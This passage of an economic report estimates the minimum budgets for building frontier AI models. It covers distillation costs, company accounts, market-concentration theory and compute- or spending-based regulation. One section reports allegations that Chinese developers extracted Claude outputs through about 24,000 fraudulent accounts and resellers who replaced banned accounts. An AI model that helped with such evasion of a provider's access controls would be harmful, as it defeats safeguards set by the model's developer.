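Copying takes time. Epoch allows three months for a new training run, even if the follower understands the leader's method on the day of release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after the Claude model it matched, so most of the work was probably under way before Moonshot could study that model, though a short round of extra post-training on Kimi K3 would be quicker than a new run. A follower this close behind has to find some of the methods itself.

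Epoch also considers whether followers find new methods faster than leaders, and doubts it. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. Epoch points out that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models all came from OpenAI and Google. Followers do have some advantages. Having few chips pushes them to look for savings, and leaders take a bigger risk when they try an unusual idea because their training runs are many times larger.

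### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch considers this the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up, because it helps followers more than leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from.

Training on the outputs of a leader's model is also cheap. In the earlier synthetic-data example, a correct answer to a hard question cost $375 from a model that rarely solved it, but would cost $15 from a leader's model that solved it half the time. The follower can also have the leader's model write tasks and grade answers instead of paying experts to do so.

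Distillation does not need many answers from the original model. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into other models. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $60,000.

Distillation has had uneven results. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its training included distillation, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain in that case. Overall, Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

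Distillation also leaves some costs in place. Epoch cites Nathan Lambert's argument that a model learns to reason across many kinds of tasks mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A follower therefore still has to buy or build training environments and pay for the chips to run them.

#### The allegations against MiniMax and others

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said resellers spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

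Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It caught the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model in question. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $1.5 million, about 1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. The resellers' prices are unknown, but they would have to be many times higher for the total to be a significant share of that spending.

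Independent researchers have mostly discussed how much the data would help, not whether MiniMax took it. Lambert thought so many tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and Epoch agreed. Denain and Wu found the allegation consistent with MiniMax's accounts. None of them could check the attribution, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the logs. MiniMax's shares rose 5.5% the morning after the accusation, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, so investors do not seem to have expected it to harm the company much.

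Other accusations followed. In June, Anthropic told officials that Alibaba had run the largest campaign it knew of

Anthropic has accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models, according to a letter reported by Karen Freifeld in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The law and policy site Just Security reports that OpenAI has made similar claims about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Both companies have a reason to press these claims because they compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic also argued in a post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

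After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the statement, which also called distillation widespread in both countries. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) ("Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its models for 'distillation' training") reports that the ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law.

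Distillation probably does not explain everything Moonshot achieved. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert attributed Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and environments, with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Do followers run fewer experiments?

If followers learn from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. Denain and Wu tested this prediction with the shares given earlier (9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax).

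For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If a leader needs OpenAI's ratio, Z.ai managed with 76% of a leader's spending on other R&D compute per dollar of final training, and MiniMax with 36%.

MiniMax therefore fits the prediction, and the alleged distillation would help explain why. But excluding its video models, its share is about the same as Z.ai's.

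Z.ai does not clearly fit. Its share is probably somewhat overstated and falls within the range of estimates for OpenAI, which vary with how OpenAI's accounts are read. Z.ai may have learned from the leaders' outputs too. Denain and Wu mention that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. They give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

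Denain and Wu acknowledge that data from three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle the question. The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a follower saves. A follower that borrows better methods needs fewer experiments and a smaller final run, and if both shrink in proportion, the ratio stays the same. MiniMax's yearly R&D compute cost about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, and Z.ai's about a twenty-third. A follower can also spend its savings on its own experiments to try to overtake a competitor.

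### When leaders hold back

Followers' costs depend partly on what the leaders allow them to see. Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for it. Epoch notes that the leaders could also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers.

Anthropic has already tried restricting a model for security reasons. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong cyberattack abilities. Z.ai could not have bought ordinary access to Mythos Preview, though it could have learned from weaker models that were on sale. Withholding one model kept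 Anthropic ahead for months, which is about how far followers lag anyway.

Withholding every strong model would hinder followers more, since they would have only older outputs to train on, but leaders would lose the sales that pay for their chips. They would lose less by delaying public release while using the new model for research. Epoch expects leaders to gain from running more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

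Copying and distillation can help a follower match a leader but not surpass one. If the leading developers slowed down together, as Amodei has proposed, followers would at first close the gap at their usual low cost. After that they would have to find each improvement themselves, and OpenAI's $9.40 of experiments for every dollar of final training would be a better guide to their budgets than MiniMax's $3.40.

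## Adding up the minimum budget

A floor is the smallest yearly budget that lets an organisation build a system of a given capability. Based on the costs priced so far, the floor varies greatly depending on whether the organisation wants to match what the leaders had a year ago, stay a few months behind them, or be among them.

Real budgets are the best evidence of the minimum, but nobody in this industry has tried to spend as little as possible, so a thriftier organisation might manage with less. A newcomer might instead need more, because it would have to pay for the kinds of mistakes that established companies made years ago.

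### Matching last year's leaders

Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family, has the most complete cost accounting. At $2 each, its 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million. The 4.9 million hours on slower chips for synthetic data would add about $5 million at $1 each. The staffing figure is a guess, but 50 people for a year at $500,000 each would cost $25 million. The whole project would then cost about $47 million, with more than half going to staff.

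The larger version of Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that final run would cost $14 million, nearly five times as much as Olmo 3's final runs. The developers paid no commercial rent because they used a publicly funded supercomputer, but other Swiss researchers went without those hours, a real cost that no budget for the model includes.

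Neither project came close to matching the best models of its time, so their budgets have to be scaled up to estimate the cost of matching the leading models of a year ago. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so that is a high estimate for most leading models of late 2025. A run of that size costs about $225 million. A year later, with chips 1.49 times better and methods six times better, matching it costs $25 million. If the rest of the compute budget keeps the same proportions as Olmo 3's, total compute costs 7.2 times that. The estimate, shown here in millions of dollars, also includes a team of 200 and 10,000 expert-written tasks.

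| Item | Olmo-sized model | Leaders' level of a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 3 | 25 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 14 | 115 |
| Chips for synthetic data | 5 | 41 |
| Staff | 25 | 100 |
| Expert-written tasks | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 47 | 288 |

The $288 million total is sensitive to two guesses. If methods improve only 2.7x a year, it rises to about $510 million. It falls to about $207 million if development takes four times the compute of the final run, the top of the 1.2x to 4x range that Cottier and colleagues judged likely for models up to GPT-4.

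An organisation with a fixed target pays this minimum budget once. If it waited another year, its compute would cost about $20 million and the total would drop to $127 million, 84% of it for people and expert tasks. An organisation that wants to stay one year behind the leaders is a slow follower, and its compute bill grows with theirs.

Most organisations that want last year's capability have no reason to build their own model. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders in December 2026, and anyone can download it. Building from scratch makes sense for those who need to know exactly what went into a model, or who fear losing access to models built by others.

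### Following closely

MiniMax and Z.ai are the only close followers with detailed public accounts. The next table shows Epoch AI's figures for both companies as yearly rates, alongside Anthropic's, in millions of dollars. The last column doubles the operating costs that Anthropic reported in its prospectus for the first half of 2026.

| | MiniMax, 2025 | Z.ai, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026, doubled |
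|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 419 | 624 | 9,700 | 34,000 |
| Serving customers | 51 (12%) | 18 (3%) | 2,700 (28%) | under 6,000 (under 18%) |
| Everything else | 368 | 606 | 7,000 | over 28,000 |

"Everything else" still includes advertising and offices. MiniMax spent about $250 million a year on R&D compute and staff, and Z.ai spent about $510 million.

Both companies pay Chinese wages. At $500,000 per employee, the same compute and headcount would have cost about $380 million at MiniMax and $810 million at Z.ai. A follower outside China should plan to spend an amount in that range, or hire far fewer people than Z.ai did.

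These are also 2025 budgets. To keep pace with the leaders, a developer must about triple its compute spending each year, even after allowing for better chips. At that rate, MiniMax's R&D compute would cost around $570 million in 2026.

MiniMax was aiming higher than the leaders of a year ago, so its budget looks oddly small beside the $288 million estimate for matching them. Lower pay explains some of this, and distillation probably explains some more. The estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that a developer with a known target would run as many experiments per dollar of final training as the Allen Institute did.

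### Leading

Anthropic's costs in 2025 were $9.7 billion according to press reports and $12.7 billion according to its draft prospectus. Both are well below the $34 billion that Cape Fear Advisors gives for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's models competed with OpenAI's throughout, so a company could be among the leaders in 2025 for roughly $10 billion to $13 billion, including the cost of serving its customers.

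The price had risen steeply by the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's operating costs were $17.0 billion, of which less than $3.0 billion went on serving customers. The remaining $14 billion is twice what Epoch's table gives for the whole of 2025, but it includes sales staff and other costs that a pure research organisation would avoid. Counting only R&D compute (at least $6.0 billion) and R&D staff (an estimated $2.1 billion) gives $8.1 billion, or about $16 billion a year.

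Spending this much does not guarantee a place among the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned chips equal to about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. Meta also uses its chips to rank posts and advertisements, so its AI laboratory probably had less computing power than OpenAI. The laboratory had far more than any Chinese follower but still trailed the leaders.

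### Halving the price of computing

Suppose the price of all computing halves, including computing used to serve customers. If compute is a share *s* of a company's costs and the company buys the same amount as before, its total costs fall to 1 − *s*/2 of their previous level. The table gives the new total as a percentage of the old under four assumptions about how the company responds.

| After the price halves, the company buys | MiniMax | Z.ai | Anthropic, 2025 |
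|---|---|---|---|
| The same quantities | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Twice the R&D compute, the same serving | 94% | 99% | 86% |
| Twice all computing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as much of everything | 143% | 138% | 130% |

On the current trend, the price of computing halves in about 1.7 years. If quantities stayed fixed, that would save each company roughly a third of its costs. Anthropic would still pay 65% of its original costs, or 71% if its 2025 costs are taken from the draft prospectus, which is in line with the two Chinese companies. The estimated cost of matching last year's leaders would fall to 69% of its original level. If computing were free, MiniMax would still pay 43% of its bill, Z.ai 38% and Anthropic 30%.

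The saving almost disappears once a company spends it on more experiments. In the last row, the company also doubles its staff, offices and data, all at full price, and ends up paying more than before. Anthropic's recent growth looks most like that row. Its compute spending rose 3.8x from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and its headcount nearly tripled.

The saving at fixed quantities would be larger if companies replaced some staff with AI agents, whose cost falls with the price of computing.

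### Spreading the cost over sales

A developer pays for research and training once, however many customers then use the model. The cost per customer therefore falls as sales grow, and a company covers its costs only when it sells enough:

*break-even revenue* = *costs other than serving* ÷ *gross margin*

With the press figures for 2025, Anthropic had $7.0 billion of other costs and kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. It needed $17.5 billion of revenue to break even, nearly four times the $4.5 billion it had. MiniMax kept about 28 cents on the dollar and needed $1.3 billion a year, 18 times its actual revenue. Z.ai kept 67 cents, because it spent so little on serving, and still needed 17 times its revenue. (These figures treat computing as the only cost that grows with sales.)

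Anthropic broke even in the second quarter of 2026 but not in the third. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline leasing aircraft. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it owes the money whether or not customers appear. Its compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter while revenue rose 144%, but in the third quarter compute costs rose 77% and revenue only 47%.

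This problem is worse for a newcomer, which has to pay for the model before it has any customers. It also competes for chips with companies that already have them. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the total would use about 80% within five years.

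### Why leaders' costs grow with the market

High fixed costs alone do not keep a market small, as the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover by leaving the market, such as money spent training a model that is now out of date. Sutton called sunk costs exogenous when technology determines them, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous when companies choose them to make customers prefer their product, as with advertising and research.

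The exogenous case is the simpler one. Suppose *N* equally good companies share a market in which customers spend *S* a year. In the model Sutton used, each company has revenue of *S*/*N* and keeps a margin of 1/*N*, because more rivals push prices closer to cost. That leaves each of them *S*/*N*² to pay its fixed cost, *F*. New companies enter until the two are equal:

*N* = √(*S* ÷ *F*)

With a fixed cost of $400 million a year, about MiniMax's level, a $10 billion market has room for five companies and a $40 billion market for ten. If developers had to pay only the technical minimum, growth in AI sales would keep bringing in new ones.

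In the endogenous case, each company decides how much to spend on quality. Let *γ* be the percentage by which development costs rise for each 1% gain in quality, as customers judge it. Companies still enter until development costs equal *S*/*N*², so a further 1% of quality costs *γ*% of *S*/*N*². That 1% also attracts customers from rivals, and in the model it raises the company's yearly profit by 1% of 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³. Companies keep spending until the gain equals the cost:

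*γ* × *S*/*N*² = 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³, so (*N* − 1)²/*N* = *γ*/2

The number of companies the market has room for does not depend on its size. If *γ* is 4, there is room for three companies whether customers spend $40 billion or $200 billion, and if *γ* is 10, there is room for six. But staying in costs more in a larger market. With *γ* at 4, each company's development spending under the formula is about $2.9 billion in the smaller market and $14.4 billion in the larger one.

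Cheaper chips don't change the budget either, unless they change *γ*. They lower the cost of every level of quality, but each company still spends *S*/*N*² and ends up with a better model. In the third row of the sensitivity table, the price halves, the company buys twice as much, and its total spending stays the same. On this account, the leaders' minimum budget depends mainly on how much customers are willing to spend, and little on the technical cost of training a model.

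Sutton checked his theory against 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with heavy advertising, a few companies kept a large share of sales even in the biggest markets, while in the others, larger markets could support many small producers.

AI development fits the endogenous case reasonably well. Anthropic's compute spending has risen along with its sales, although the computation needed for any given capability has been falling. The fit is loose because companies in the model cover their costs, while most AI developers have been relying on investors' money in the hope of a much larger market later.

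### Concentration and cheap followers

In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, by the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, warned that the fixed costs of training gave the market a strong tendency towards concentration. By the time of their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the lead was gone. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes, and OpenAI's top-ranked model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's in a given comparison.

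They described the competition as close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Such prices leave no money for research. Fierce competition can therefore lead to concentration, because companies that cannot recover their fixed costs eventually run out of investors.

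They worried that in the longer run the market could tip, with an early leader pulling further ahead. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. Anthropic's accounts support the second worry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that these sales bring in over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue. These companies also sell Anthropic its computing power, and Google and Amazon build competing models. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them.

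The main counterargument is that if a company with a twentieth of Anthropic's budget can offer similar capability a few months later, a leader has only those months to earn back its research spending. Nolan reports that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Followers may have caused some of that reduction, but so may OpenAI and Google, and $600 million is less than 4% of the quarter's revenue.

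So far, companies behind the frontier have earned little of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how much the Chinese companies' models are used, since they charge less and give many models away. But buyers evidently pay a great deal for models that are a few months ahead, at least for work such as programming.

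Sutton's theory allows for low-cost producers in a concentrated market. In frozen food, heavily advertised brands sold to households, while companies that advertised little supplied caterers, who cared mostly about price. A similar division in AI would leave a few leaders with enormous budgets and a larger number of followers, each with a minimum budget in the hundreds of millions.

### Who entered and who left

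Korinek and Vipra's snapshot from November 2024 is a convenient starting point for checking these minimum costs. Its top four developers were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed the developers with the most computing power as the same four plus Meta, which also has a large budget.

xAI is the last company to have entered from nothing. It reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. By the end of 2025 its two main data centres held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s. Renting much of that capacity to Anthropic looks like a retreat, but xAI also plans to expand the newer centre to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

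Three American startups, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025. That would last almost five years at MiniMax's 2025 rate of spending. It would cover Anthropic's costs other than serving for about three and a half months at the 2025 rate, and for less than a month at the early 2026 rate. These startups can afford to follow the leaders or pursue an unusual idea, but they would need many times more money to compete with the leaders on scale.

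Korinek and Vipra named three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Zhipu AI and Qwen, as ranking very close behind the top four laboratories in their snapshot. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in January 2026, as MiniMax did, and raised money that its sales could not provide. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, which can fund it from other businesses. 01.AI had neither source of money, and in early 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop training the largest models and concentrate on applications and smaller models.

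Amazon could afford to spend as much as the leading developers, but its Ergo model, released in December 2026, was about six months behind the best closed models. Amazon made the model's weights free to download.

These cases are consistent with the estimated floors but cannot confirm them, because a company that spends $200 million, fails and closes rarely publishes accounts. The visible followers are therefore the ones whose budgets were large enough.

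### Rules that depend on computation

Governments have to decide which developers count as being at the frontier, and these minimum costs affect how well each definition works. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the American think tank Third Way, notes that laws most often use the amount of computation in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California.

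Caputo (2025) explains why regulating AI by training compute once seemed sensible. Pretraining needed huge numbers of chips, which regulators could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted the model's capabilities. The rules applied to a few large companies that could afford to comply. Caputo argues that the pretraining era is ending, which undermines rules that depend on it. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

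Falling costs weaken a computation threshold in two ways. Better chips make it cheaper to cross, so it also covers smaller developers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million today and would cost about $10 million in two years, within reach of many universities. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability while staying below the threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now could be matched with 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, below even the European threshold. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold case by case, but only if it knows about them.

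The effect is already visible in Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which fall below California's threshold. The state's main duties can still apply to the company if its largest model exceeds the threshold.

Adding a cost threshold does not solve the problem. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $225 million at current prices. If chips improve at the present rate, it will cost less than $100 million in a little over two years, and the bill would no longer have covered models just above its FLOP threshold.

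### Rules that depend on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. One way to identify these developers is by their spending on AI research. Regulating the developer suits risks that do not belong to any single model, such as weak protection against theft or internal use of unreleased systems. It also leaves small developers alone, and a company cannot escape it by training more efficiently.

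The accounts suggest that such a line would be easy to draw, at least for now. In 2025, R&D compute and all staff together cost MiniMax about $250 million and Z.ai about $510 million, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute alone. Any threshold between $1 billion and $3 billion would separate Anthropic from the other two, so lawmakers would not have to choose the number very precisely.

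The most serious objection is that the same wide gap leaves followers below a spending threshold. A rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion would have covered Anthropic but missed Z.ai, whose freely downloadable GLM-5.3 had strong cyberattack abilities. (Enforcing an American or European rule against a Chinese company is a separate difficulty.) The better followers become at copying, the more capability they can build below any such threshold.

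Regulators would also have trouble measuring the spending. Google and Meta do not report what their AI laboratories spend, and SpaceX's accounts combine xAI with its rocket business. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that even Anthropic's prospectus omits the number of tokens it processes, its cost per token and how much of its contracted computing is in use. They want the American securities regulator to require standard figures from AI companies, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report their output and cost per barrel. A spending threshold would also need a standard definition of research, or companies could stay under it by counting research costs as the cost of serving customers.

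Dollars are also a poor measure of an organisation that does not pay market prices. The Apertus team used a public supercomputer, and a government laboratory could do the same on a much larger scale. Using revenue instead, as California does with its $500 million threshold, leaves out a startup that has raised $2 billion from investors but has no product to sell.

A fixed dollar threshold also becomes less strict as computing gets cheaper. After two years on the current trend, $1 billion buys 2.2 times as much computation, and better methods further increase what that computation can achieve. A developer could spend $900 million every year and exceed what $1 billion bought when lawmakers set the threshold, without ever coming under the rule.
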